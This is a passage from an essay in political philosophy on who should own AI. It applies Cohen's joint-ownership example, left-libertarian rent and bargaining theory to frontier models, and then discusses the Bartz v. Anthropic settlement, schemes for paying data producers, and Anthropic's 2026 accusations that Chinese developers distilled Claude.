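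A libertarian has to judge Able's self-ownership and the worker's by the same standard. If both are good enough, self-ownership is compatible with equality. If both are worthless, a society that leaves some people with nothing does not respect self-ownership either. Cohen concluded that Nozick and the egalitarian both have trouble making room for real freedom. He later tried to persuade his readers to reject self-ownership altogether. Miller already rejects it, and if a disaster left too few blood donors, he would let the government choose people by lot and require a pint from each.

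### What the libertarian critics say

Tom Palmer, a libertarian philosopher, attacked the equal split. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* recounts his objection that Able decides how hard to work. Infirm's veto secures him enough to live on, but Able could refuse to grow more than they both need to survive unless he gets most of the surplus. Suppose that each man needs 2 units to survive, which leaves 6 to divide. Able could threaten to stop at 4 units unless he gets 5 of the 6. Palmer finds this threat highly credible. But Infirm can threaten to forbid any planting beyond 4 units unless he gets 3 of the 6, and both men would lose the same surplus if either threat were carried out. Palmer also suggested that Able could let part of his talent decay, but Able would then lose his own share of the surplus too. Able's real advantage seems to be that he can work slowly and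 blame the smaller harvest on the weather. Palmer is right that nothing guarantees 5 units each, but he has not shown that Able's talent would get him more than Infirm.

*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* accepts Cohen's comparison between Able and the worker for a world of only two people. It then adds more people. Each new property owner is another possible employer for the worker, who needs only one to agree, whereas each new joint owner is another person who can stop Able by refusing permission. This is a good reason to prefer the worker's world, but it depends on the owners being numerous and independent. A researcher who needs a frontier-sized cluster of chips has only a few companies to ask.

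Another libertarian, Eric Mack, tried to make self-ownership more than formal without giving up private property. He added a "self-ownership proviso", which roughly forbids people from using their property in ways that leave others unable to use their own powers. Palomino Flores (2020), in *La propiedad de uno mismo*, replies that a system of collective property can also satisfy the proviso. Giving everyone a veto over everything would presumably violate it, but common land with reasonable rules of access would not.

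Richard Epstein and Am Feallsanach have also criticized the example. The published reply to them and to Palmer is that they mistake its role. Cohen needed an arrangement in which people own themselves and talent brings no special reward, only so that he could ask what Nozick could say against it. Cohen accepted that joint ownership would be a terrible way to run a farm, but that does not matter for this purpose. Another part of the reply is that it does not matter much for political philosophy whether the world started out unowned or jointly owned. The reply seems right about Cohen's argument against Nozick. But anyone who hoped to base a public veto over AI on Able and Infirm would still need an argument for joint ownership, because Cohen assumed it and never argued that it was true.

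### Paying rent instead of asking permission

Left-libertarians look for a way to keep Able free to act and still give Infirm something. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, combine full self-ownership with the view that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian sense. They list several things this could mean:

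- Everyone may use natural resources, but nobody may appropriate them.
- Using or appropriating them requires collective approval, for example by a majority.
- Anyone may appropriate them without asking, but has to pay everyone an equal share of what the rights would fetch on a competitive market. Hillel Steiner defends something like this.
- Anyone may appropriate as much as is compatible with everyone having an equally valuable opportunity for a good life. Michael Otsuka defends something like this.

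Suppose ten people live on an island and competing farmers would pay up to 10 bushels a year for a certain field. Under a scheme like Steiner's, whoever takes the field pays 10 bushels into a fund, and each islander, including the farmer, gets 1 back. A farmer who grows 30 bushels keeps 21. If she improves her methods and grows 50, she keeps 41, because the rent depends on what others would pay for the field, not on what she grows. She needs nobody's permission to farm it, and her neighbors share only the value of the land.

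The scheme does less for Infirm. His only use for a field is to rent it to Able, so with only two people the competitive rent might be very low. A critical notice of Cohen's book, *G.A. Cohen, Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1998), warns that competitive values depend on market conditions that somebody has to specify and defend. Otsuka's scheme helps Infirm directly by allowing talented people a smaller share. In the table, Infirm gets 4 units if he starts with four-fifths of the field, and Able can still feed himself if they fall out.

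The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism*, describes the position as splitting the difference between the libertarian right, which lets people own both their talents and external resources, and the egalitarian left, which gives them a strong claim to neither. She doubts that any libertarian principle could justify compensating people for having less talent. Vallentyne and colleagues reply that self-ownership and a fair division of resources are two independent principles, and that some of them are "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians". But then a reader who starts from self-ownership alone has no reason to accept the rent.

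A more immediate difficulty for AI is what counts as a natural resource. Vallentyne and colleagues exclude anything that a person has transformed, so chairs and cleared fields do not qualify, and neither do chips or weights. An AI developer would owe rent on the land under a data center, and someone in the supply chain would owe it on the copper and the cooling water. A warehouse owner would owe the same rent for the same site. AI would raise the rent only to the extent that developers bid against each other for good sites.

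Left-libertarians disagree about whether to share only the value of unimproved resources or also the value of the opportunities to improve them. The broader view might cover the opportunity to be among the first to build a frontier model, but that would be hard to price. At the other extreme, the economist Israel Kirzner would charge no rent even for land. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*, which rejects the argument, Kirzner held that people who discover a resource really create it and are therefore entitled to it.

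### A developer that can leave

A frontier developer can be compared to Able and the public to Infirm, assuming for now that the public has a veto. Neither side would starve if they failed to agree. The developer could keep selling its current models, and the public could keep using them. The bargain therefore depends on how much each side would gain from the new model and what each could get elsewhere.

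Let the new model be worth 100 to the two sides together, over and above its costs. If neither has an alternative, the rule gives 50 to each. But suppose the developer could move to another country and make 60 there, while the public would get nothing. Then a deal adds only 40, and the shares are

developer: 60 + (100 − 60) ÷ 2 = 80

public: 0 + (100 − 60) ÷ 2 = 20.

If the developer could make the full 100 abroad, the public's permission would be worth nothing. The public can improve its position by finding alternatives. If it could get 20 from an open-weight model instead, it would end up with 30 and the developer with 70. It could also make leaving less attractive to the developer. If the public had no alternative, but enough countries insisted on similar terms that the developer could make only 20 abroad, the developer would get 60 and the public 40.

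How easily a developer can leave depends on which part of the system it has to move. It can easily transfer model weights to another country, but it cannot move a data center. Before construction, the developer can still invest elsewhere. The public's veto over a data center is therefore worth more after construction, when the public could use it to demand a much larger share. A developer that foresees this will either refuse to build or insist on a binding agreement first.

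Developers are also in a hurry, because the leading companies' advantage over open-weight models lasts only several months. People who bargain under time pressure usually get a worse deal, so a public body that could delay a release by three months would have considerable bargaining power, even if it could not block the release permanently.

Cohen warned that a veto can exist only on paper. He imagined that one person owned everybody else while the land remained in joint ownership. The people he owned would do as well as Infirm if they could really use their vetoes, but if they had to vote as their owner told them, the joint ownership would be a sham. A public agency that depends on the developer for its technical staff and information might likewise have a veto it can't really use. The voting block in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, discussed later, raises the same issue.

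### A thousand signatures

So far the public has acted as one person, but in Cohen's sense of joint ownership each member of it has a veto. Suppose that a project needs the consent of a thousand people, and each of them, independently of the others, agrees with probability 0.999. The chance that all of them agree is

0.999 × 0.999 × … (1,000 times) = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So a proposal that practically everyone likes fails 63 percent of the time. With ten thousand people, the chance of success is about 1 in 22,000. With the 193 member states of the United Nations, it is 82 percent. People who talk to each other do not decide independently, so the real odds could be better. They could also be worse, because anyone who knows the project needs their signature has a reason to hold out for a payment.

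Approval is much easier to get by majority vote than when everyone has a veto. If each of the thousand people agrees with a probability of only 0.6, a majority will almost certainly approve. But the minority loses the protection a veto gave it, since 501 people could vote to let the developer do something that the other 499 find intolerable.

The legal scholar Michael Heller used the term "anticommons" for a situation in which so many people can block the use of a resource that it goes to waste. In the 1990s he noticed that many Moscow shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the sidewalk outside. Several agencies and groups had rights in each shop, such as the right to lease it or to receive the revenue, and a newcomer needed all of them to agree. Hardin's herders have the opposite problem, since they ruin a pasture because no one can keep the others out. Heller and Rebecca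 Eisenberg later raised the same worry about biomedical research, where a scientist might need licenses to many patents to develop one product.

Joint owners can protect themselves against this. According to the critical notice of Cohen, James Grunebaum holds that natural resources are jointly owned but thinks the owners will usually find it most sensible to rent them out and divide the money equally. They would need to agree only once, on the renting, though it is unclear how all of humanity would reach even that agreement.

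Another option is to change what happens if they disagree. In Cohen's version, nobody may use the land until everyone agrees. The philosopher Allan Gibbard explored a version in which everyone may use it until they agree on something else. The critical notice finds this much more plausible, but still objects that people should not need the actual consent of others to appropriate things. In AI, Gibbard's rule would let a developer train and run a model without asking anyone, but the developer would need everyone's agreement to exclude others from using it. Under Cohen's rule, the developer would need everyone's agreement even to start training. A proposal for joint ownership of AI therefore needs to specify which default applies, because a single holdout could prevent the model from being built under Cohen's rule, but could only stop it from being closed to others under Gibbard's.

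### Does a copyable good give anyone a veto?

Infirm's veto over the field serves a purpose besides bargaining, because land planted with Able's wheat can't be used for anything else. Model weights are non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't prevent another's, so someone who forbids their use gains nothing unless he can sell his permission. He is like Infirm in the case where Able can feed only one person. Cohen thought only spite or envy could explain Infirm's refusal in that case.

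The critical notice proposes two conditions for resources that everyone may use. First, when more people want to use a resource at once than can, each user should pay the competitive value of the use. Second, nobody should end up worse off, in some relevant way, than if the resource had gone unused. The fee would apply to busy chips but not to model weights, while the second condition applies to both. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients are worse off even though their own copies of the model still work.

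Self-ownership gives the patients the right to object even if they own no part of the model, just as a man may stop his neighbor from shooting at him without owning a share in the gun. Vallentyne and colleagues point out that full self-ownership, read strictly, forbids any action with even a tiny chance of physically affecting someone who has not consented. If a firefighter accidentally sends a chip of stone flying a hundred yards and it flicks your hand, he has violated your rights. On this reading, every person on Earth could veto a model that had a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring them, and could veto almost any other activity for the same reason.

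They expect most people with libertarian sympathies to reject that result, and describe a looser version. It allows exceptions when the harm is very unlikely, trivial or not reasonably foreseeable, or when the benefits to others are enormous. It still rules out actions that are very likely to injure someone seriously, unless those actions prevent a catastrophe. It does not settle what to do about a small chance of killing a very large number of people, the risk that most worries critics of frontier AI.

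Any grounds for a veto would come from the effects of creating or releasing a model. Training uses chips and electricity that others could have used, which is a reason to charge developers for the chips. Release can expose people to harm, and serious danger can be a reason to forbid the project. A veto that covers only later use is too late once a developer has published the model's weights.

Non-rivalry also counts against the developer's own control of a model. If the public needs a better reason than ownership to stop people from running the model, so does a company that wants to stop them from copying it. The cost of training justifies exclusion only until the company has earned that money back, and the danger of misuse would justify restrictions no matter who owned the weights.

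The public also differs from Infirm because it helped to make the product. In a footnote, Cohen quotes Willa Cather's novel *Death Comes for the Archbishop*, in which a bishop tells a friend who cooks well that there are "nearly one thousand years of history in this soup". Cohen thought that socialists tend to exaggerate how much talented people depend on others, and he found Nozick's reply to this kind of argument persuasive. But an AI developer needs copies of other people's work to train its model, whereas a cook who learned from tradition did not need a copy of every earlier cook's recipes. Some authors can also name the books that the developer took.

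## The books used by Anthropic: claims on training data

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright owners of nearly half a million books. Copyright did not help most of the people whose writing went into the training data, so their claim needs a different argument.

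### What Anthropic copied

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic acquired pirated books. In early 2021, when the company had just started, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog".

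Anthropic later became uneasy about the pirated books but kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, many of them secondhand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

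Anthropic put all the books into a central library that it meant to keep forever. Engineers picked out sets of books for training and copied each book several more times, for example to strip out page numbers and convert the words into tokens. They particularly valued good writing. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but it would have had to spend more on other things, such as staff writers to produce good examples.

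### What the judge decided

American law lets people copy a copyrighted work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, Judge Alsup applied these factors separately to each group of copies.

| Copies | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Made to train models | Yes | Training produced something new, and no infringing text reached users |
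| Scans of printed books that Anthropic had bought | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy |
| Pirated books kept in the library | No | Anthropic could have paid for them, and kept them even when it had no plans to train on them |

The authors argued that training a model on their books was like using them to teach a person to write, and that they should be able to refuse. Alsup accepted the comparison but concluded that they could not refuse. He reasoned that people may have to pay to get a book, but nobody charges them again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also expected models to flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well has the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition.

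His treatment of license fees is less satisfying. He assumed that a market in training licenses could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market. Yet authors are entitled to the fees if training without a license is not fair use, which was the question he had to decide.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case. But he rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with little effort. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

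The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on September 29, 2026, that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a legal search tool on them, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ROSS hoped to compete with Westlaw, a legal research service. The court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, which writes new text. Alsup had drawn the same distinction when Bartz's lawyers cited the lower court's ruling against ROSS. He thought Claude was more like a tool that reads court opinions and briefs and then writes new legal text. The ROSS ruling therefore leaves open whether a chatbot's developer needs permission. A legal publisher could still argue that lawyers who get their answers from a chatbot stop paying for the publisher's service, just as they might have done with ROSS.

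### What the $1.5 billion pays for

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, and Anthropic settled before it began. The law sets damages for each work at $750 or more for ordinary infringement, with a maximum of $150,000. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the number of works on the settlement list as 482,460, so a jury could have awarded anything from

482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million

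to

482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion.

(The list is much shorter than the seven million pirated files because many files were duplicates and the settlement covers only books with timely US copyright registrations.)

The settlement comes to about $3,100 per work. Owners claimed payment for 440,490 of the works, and the unclaimed money goes to the other claimants. After about $102 million in lawyers' fees, each claimed work should therefore receive around

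($1,500 million − $102 million) ÷ 440,490 ≈ $3,170,

less some expenses. Authors and publishers then divide the money between them.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. According to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), she addressed 54 objections and comments, some from authors who thought the sum was small compared with the legal maximum. She answered that a trial could have left them with nothing, and that courts might have struck down a multibillion-dollar award as excessive.

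Legally, Anthropic is paying for downloading and keeping pirated books, though the Associated Press (2026) describes the money as payment for using them to train Claude. Anthropic must now destroy the files. Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use, and the Authors Guild reports Anthropic's assurance that it used neither Library Genesis nor Pirate Library Mirror to train any model it released commercially. Authors may still sue over anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025, and over its models' output. But under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book owes the authors nothing more for training on it.

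The newsletter Humane Ingenuity suggests that the $1.5 billion deal may have been as good for Anthropic as for the authors, given how much the industry spends on chips and data centers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about that much on compute and infrastructure every two weeks.

### Anthropic's memo on paying for data

The lawsuit also revealed an internal Anthropic memo from the summer of 2021, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". The memo's author warned that a few large companies were training models on many people's labor, keeping the profits and, in the long run, making that labor obsolete. If nothing changed, the author expected creators to restrict access to their work and governments to crack down on AI in general. The fullest account of the memo is *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) by RadicalxChange, an organization that campaigns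 for new forms of ownership.

The author proposed to treat each trained model as a kind of company and to give shares in it to the people who supplied the data, in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose that these people hold 10 percent of a model that makes a profit of $1 billion, and that the training data contains ten trillion words. If words are the measure, a 100,000-word novel is one hundred-millionth of the data, so the novelist receives

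$1 billion × 0.10 ÷ 100,000,000 = $1.

In the memo's scenario, companies would grant shares voluntarily at first, and the practice would later become a norm and then a legal right.

RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) credited the proposal to Amodei, but the organization later wrote that it did not know who the author was. Amodei and his colleagues Chris Olah and Andy Jones commented in the margins. Jones compared data to farming and forestry, where many small producers depend on market rules that stop a single buyer from taking all the gains. Amodei was concerned about "collective action problems or blunt government action".

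No AI company has built such a scheme, and none would go first because it could then raise less money for chips than a rival that gives away nothing. If a developer gives away a tenth of its shares, its investors keep 90 cents of every dollar of profit, while the rival's investors keep the whole dollar.

### "My work" and "our inheritance"

Bartz complained that Anthropic had copied her novels, while the memo was about human labor in general. Both are claims on training data, but they have different grounds and would benefit different people.

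An individual creator's claim is that a developer used their work and should pay them for it. Furendal thinks licensing can handle this when the work is identifiable. Greg Rutkowski, for example, is a digital artist whose carefully described fantasy pictures had an outsized influence on early image generators. Paying people for ordinary posts and records of their behavior is much harder, because each one is practically worthless. Many people also gave up their rights before they had reason to think about training data. Programmers had been answering questions on the forum Stack Overflow since 2008, and the company cited its terms of service when it sold their answers to AI developers.

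*Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, supports the individual claim because posts are products of labor, as in Locke's theory, and some also express their author's personality. But it rejects paying users one by one as impractical. An American levy on home recording equipment once collected from many people to compensate a few in the music industry, whereas an AI levy would have to collect from a few companies and pay hundreds of millions of people. Even the copyright owners of books are hard to find. *Order on Final Approval* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the sources used to trace them, including writers' organizations, more than 170 publishers, Amazon's commercial data and web searches.

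The collective claim is that a model draws on an inheritance no one person made. Furendal treats digitized culture as a "digital commons" that earlier generations built and AI companies are enclosing. He adds that the companies' algorithms also depend on inherited knowledge. On this view, someone who has never written anything online has the same claim as Bartz.

The two claims are in tension, because if Bartz can keep others from copying her novel, it is not common property. One way to reconcile them is to treat the novel as hers and the language and storytelling techniques in it as everyone's. Copyright law makes a similar distinction. Alsup noted that Claude had picked up grammar, composition and style from thousands of works, and held that people may freely imitate a blend of good writing. His reasoning weakens Bartz's claim to payment for training, but it fits the idea that much of a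 model's value comes from things no individual owns.

Grammar and style may be unowned rather than owned by everyone together. If they are unowned, developers may use them and owe nothing. Developers owe rent only if grammar and style belong to the public in a stronger sense than being free for anyone to use, and that claim needs an argument.

### Paine's ground rent

Thomas Paine gave such an argument for land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Nobody made the earth, he reasoned, so in its natural state it was the common property of the human race. Farmers made it far more productive and were entitled to what they had added, but they could not separate the improvement from the soil, so they ended up owning both. Paine thought landowners should keep their land and pay the community a "ground rent" for the part they had not made. He proposed a tax of about 10 percent on inheritances, which would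 give everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50, as a right and not as charity.

Furendal uses Paine's proposal to support compensation for the digital commons. A developer would keep the model it trained and pay for the inherited material that went into it. But Paine was objecting to dispossession, because cultivation had deprived people of land they could otherwise have used, without compensation. When a developer copies a web page, everyone else can still read it. The web page also had an author, unlike the earth, so it is less obvious that it started out as common property.

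Paine also argued that people can't accumulate personal property without society's help, and therefore owe part of it back. This argument fits AI better because it doesn't require that anyone lost access to anything. AI companies could not have trained a model without other people's writing, but the argument applies just as well to a shipping company or a successful novelist. It justifies taxing large fortunes in general, and gives no reason to charge AI developers more than anyone else with the same wealth.

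### A power station on a stream

Landowners in England fenced off most common land between about 1600 and 1800. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) emphasizes that villagers lost a whole way of life that had depended on the commons, as well as pasture and firewood. He sees AI as the start of a new enclosure, but concedes that in a "limited view" it leaves the existing commons untouched.

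Furendal illustrates this objection by comparing AI companies to the builders of a hydroelectric plant on a stream, who own the electricity they produce but let the water flow on, so that anyone else can build another plant. The companies also add labor, for example by cleaning the data and paying people to rate a model's answers. On this view, they satisfy the Lockean proviso.

Furendal replies that the value in the digital commons will never again be as easy or cheap to extract. Writing in 2024, he pointed to reports that the leading companies had used up most of the good human writing online. The main alternative was to train on the output of other models, which research suggested could lead to "model collapse", in which errors multiply from one generation of models to the next. He also expected AI to damage the sources of new writing by filling the web with machine-made text and undermining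 the news sites that pay journalists.

Model collapse has not stopped models from improving. They improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, even as developers used more synthetic data, meaning training data produced by models. Developers can keep the old human writing and add only the model output that passes a test. This works best when a computer can check the output, as with programs and mathematical proofs. Williams acknowledges that AI has added a "staggering array" of new mathematics to the commons.

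Oderinwale and Kazlauskas judge that synthetic data can replace only some human data, because models also need varied real-world examples of unusual cases and new fields. Developers increasingly pay for these examples. Mercor, a company that hires experts to create training data, has annual revenue of about $450 million. Developers could also buy much more data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that models have used less than 0.01 percent of the world's data, and that most of the rest is in private databases or behind logins.

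Furendal was partly right about the harm, since many websites now charge for access or block the programs that collect training data. But this mainly hurts developers who arrive late. The public can still read the old pages, and some owners of new data now get paid. The first companies also didn't use up the value of the old pages, because open-weight developers have kept reaching the same capabilities within months.

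The damage to new writing is a better reason for compensation. Williams reports that Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable, and that researchers counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles from 2025 alone. Volunteers have to sort through this material, and many are losing their enthusiasm. But scraping doesn't cause this damage, since a model trained entirely on licensed books could produce just as much spam and draw just as many visitors away from Stack Overflow. This is a reason to charge developers for the use of their models, whatever data the models were trained on, and to spend the money on maintaining shared resources.

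Furendal himself concludes that the argument from the commons shows only that companies should compensate the public. A capital grant like Paine's or a basic income might be enough, and the companies could stay in private hands. He finds the case for collective ownership stronger when it rests on the danger that AI companies will become too powerful for democratic governments to control. (Proposals to give the public shares in these companies come up in a later section.)

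### The economics of sharing data

No matter who controls the data, letting only one developer use it would be wasteful. Suppose four hospitals each have a million medical scans. If each hospital sells its scans to a different developer, every developer trains on a million scans. If each hospital instead licenses its scans to all four developers, every developer trains on four million, without any new scans being made.

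The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti studied this effect. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas summarize their finding: non-rival data creates increasing returns to scale and a conflict between private incentives and social efficiency. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies that own data may hoard it for fear that a rival will use it to overtake them. Consumers do better as owners because they have no market position to defend. They can sell the same data to every interested company and withhold data they consider too private.

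The model is about data such as driving records, which people produce as they go about their lives, whereas a novelist might not write the next book without being paid. An essay in Lawfare argues that whether AI companies should pay authors depends on whether the payments would lead to more new ideas in the long run. This is a sensible way to set policy for future books, but it rules out the backward-looking part of both claims. Paying now for Bartz's existing novels, or for the inheritance that includes Dickens's, is not needed to get those books written.

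### A public data trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a remedy that fits the collective claim. A national trust, run by a board on behalf of the public, would collect data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, with conditions such as outside audits. The money would support artists and others who contribute to the commons, and help people who lose their jobs to AI. If a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion paid 5 percent, the trust would receive $1 billion a year. That could fund many grants to artists, but it is only about $3 per American.

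The trust would have to check that developers did not secretly train on other data. It could hide unusual questions and answers in the dataset, and a model that knew the answers would be identifiable as having trained on it. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether any way of hiding the questions would work reliably. The developer could also hand over versions of the weights saved during training, and inspectors could repeat parts of the process to see whether the trust's data led from one version to the next. The company renting out the chips could then confirm that the model in use was the one inspected.

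A bigger problem is the trust's weak bargaining position. Chan and colleagues think a complete ban on scraping is infeasible, and if training is fair use, developers can collect public web pages without asking the trust. To have power over developers, the trust would need data they could not get elsewhere, or a law requiring them to deal with it. Chan and colleagues suggested that governments might require large technology companies to transfer their users' data to the trust. They also warned that synthetic data would weaken the trust, and recommended starting early. Three years later, developers depend less on the kind of public text the trust was supposed to control.

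### Bargaining together

RadicalxChange wants to let the owners of training data negotiate as a group. Writers who agreed on a minimum price could be accused of illegal price-fixing. Congress made an exception for farmers in the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which allows cooperatives to sell their members' produce jointly. RadicalxChange proposes a similar antitrust exemption for data, with binding arbitration if talks fail. The Trump administration's National AI Legislative Framework also urges Congress to allow joint negotiations.

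Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde receive 25 percent of the revenue from licensing to AI companies, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union leverage.

RadicalxChange's claim that the exemption does not depend on how courts resolve the fair use dispute seems optimistic. Unlike a dairy cooperative, which can keep its milk off the market, authors can't take back books they have already sold. The publisher HarperCollins has licensed books for AI training at $5,000 each, split evenly with the authors. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a used copy for a few dollars, scan it and train on it. The developer might still pay for a license to get new material quickly or to protect itself in case other courts disagree with Alsup. But a union of authors would have little to withhold when it comes to older books.

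### Pricing data from the training run

Any of these schemes needs a way to divide the money. In theory, one could use the Shapley value, which credits each source with the average improvement it brings when added to every possible combination of the others. With only 20 sources there are

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

combinations, and a developer would in principle have to train a model on each.

Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez suggest a cheaper method, which RadicalxChange summarizes. It uses information that developers already have. The data mixture, which is the proportion of training data from each kind of source, determines how to divide the money. Scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as the amount of data grows, determine how much there is to divide. An article carried by The Living Library likewise notes that AI companies produce the information needed for pricing every time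 they train a model.

Suppose a model earns $10 billion, and the scaling laws suggest that a model trained on a tenth of the data would have earned $8 billion. The additional data was then worth $2 billion. If books make up 15 percent of the mixture, their share is $300 million, or $600 per book if there are half a million books.

The data's estimated value depends heavily on the baseline. With no data at all, the model would have earned nothing, so the data was worth the whole $10 billion, but the same is true of the chips. If only one book had been missing, the model would have earned practically the same, so each book alone was worth almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, value the data by the labor that went into it and argue that paying for that labor should be a developer's largest expense. At one cent per word,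 ten trillion words would cost $100 billion, far more than any training run. But people wrote most of those words for other reasons, and no developer would have ordered them at that price. The most a developer would pay is what it would cost to do without the books, for instance by hiring the staff writers Alsup mentioned.

Developers could also manipulate the payments, because they choose the training mixture. If books became expensive, they could use more synthetic text or more books that are out of copyright. Outsiders would need to see the mixture to check for this, and developers guard it closely. During the lawsuit, Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing what had gone into its data mixes, and then took it back.

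## Anthropic's complaint about copied models: property in weights

On February 23, 2026, eight months after Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train models on books without the authors' permission, Anthropic complained that other companies were training models on Claude without Anthropic's permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

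### What distillation takes

Distillation gave the three companies worked examples of how a stronger model handles a task, which their own models could learn from. They still needed a fairly good model to start with and the chips to train it further. They did not get Claude's weights, its training data or the results of Anthropic's unpublished experiments, and Claude works as well as it did before.

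Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, since developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to competitors using distillation to gain abilities faster and more cheaply than they could develop them on their own. The accused companies concentrated on what Claude does best, such as writing software and using other programs to carry out long tasks.

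They probably got little text by the standards of AI training. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total was 16 billion, or about a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Fortune (2026) gives the July price of Anthropic's Fable model as $50 per million tokens of output. At that price the answers would have cost

16,000 × $50 = $800,000.

Long software tasks produce more text than this, so the real figure could be ten times higher. That would still be tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

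EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports new figures that Anthropic published in September. The figures cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
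| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These counts measure how much the companies asked Claude, and leave open how much their own models improved as a result.

### Denials, threats and safeguards

None of the three companies gave a detailed public reply at first, according to AI Newspaper Today's *Anthropic Accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax of Industrial-Scale Model Distillation*. The US government took Anthropic's side. In April the White House promised to counter the distillation campaigns, though Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, did not expect the plan to frighten anyone in China. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

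The dispute escalated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that officials had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. PC Watch reproduced both posts. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of Chinese ability. The short interval is weak evidence against distillation, because Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's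 release.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers also complained about the lack of evidence. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. But in a joint advisory on September 8, quoted by CyberScoop, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of such companies' strategy. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the US government had still not put any of the six on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

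Anthropic's new safeguards could help settle who is right. The company reported in October that the safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data. If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, their models should now fall further behind. But the United States also tightened its chip rules in November, which makes the cause of any slowdown harder to identify. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing.

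The answer matters for Nozick's rule on patents, which protects people who make the same invention independently. A company that trains on Claude's outputs is not working independently of Claude. The more the open-weight developers relied on those outputs, the longer they would have needed without them.

### The charge of inconsistency

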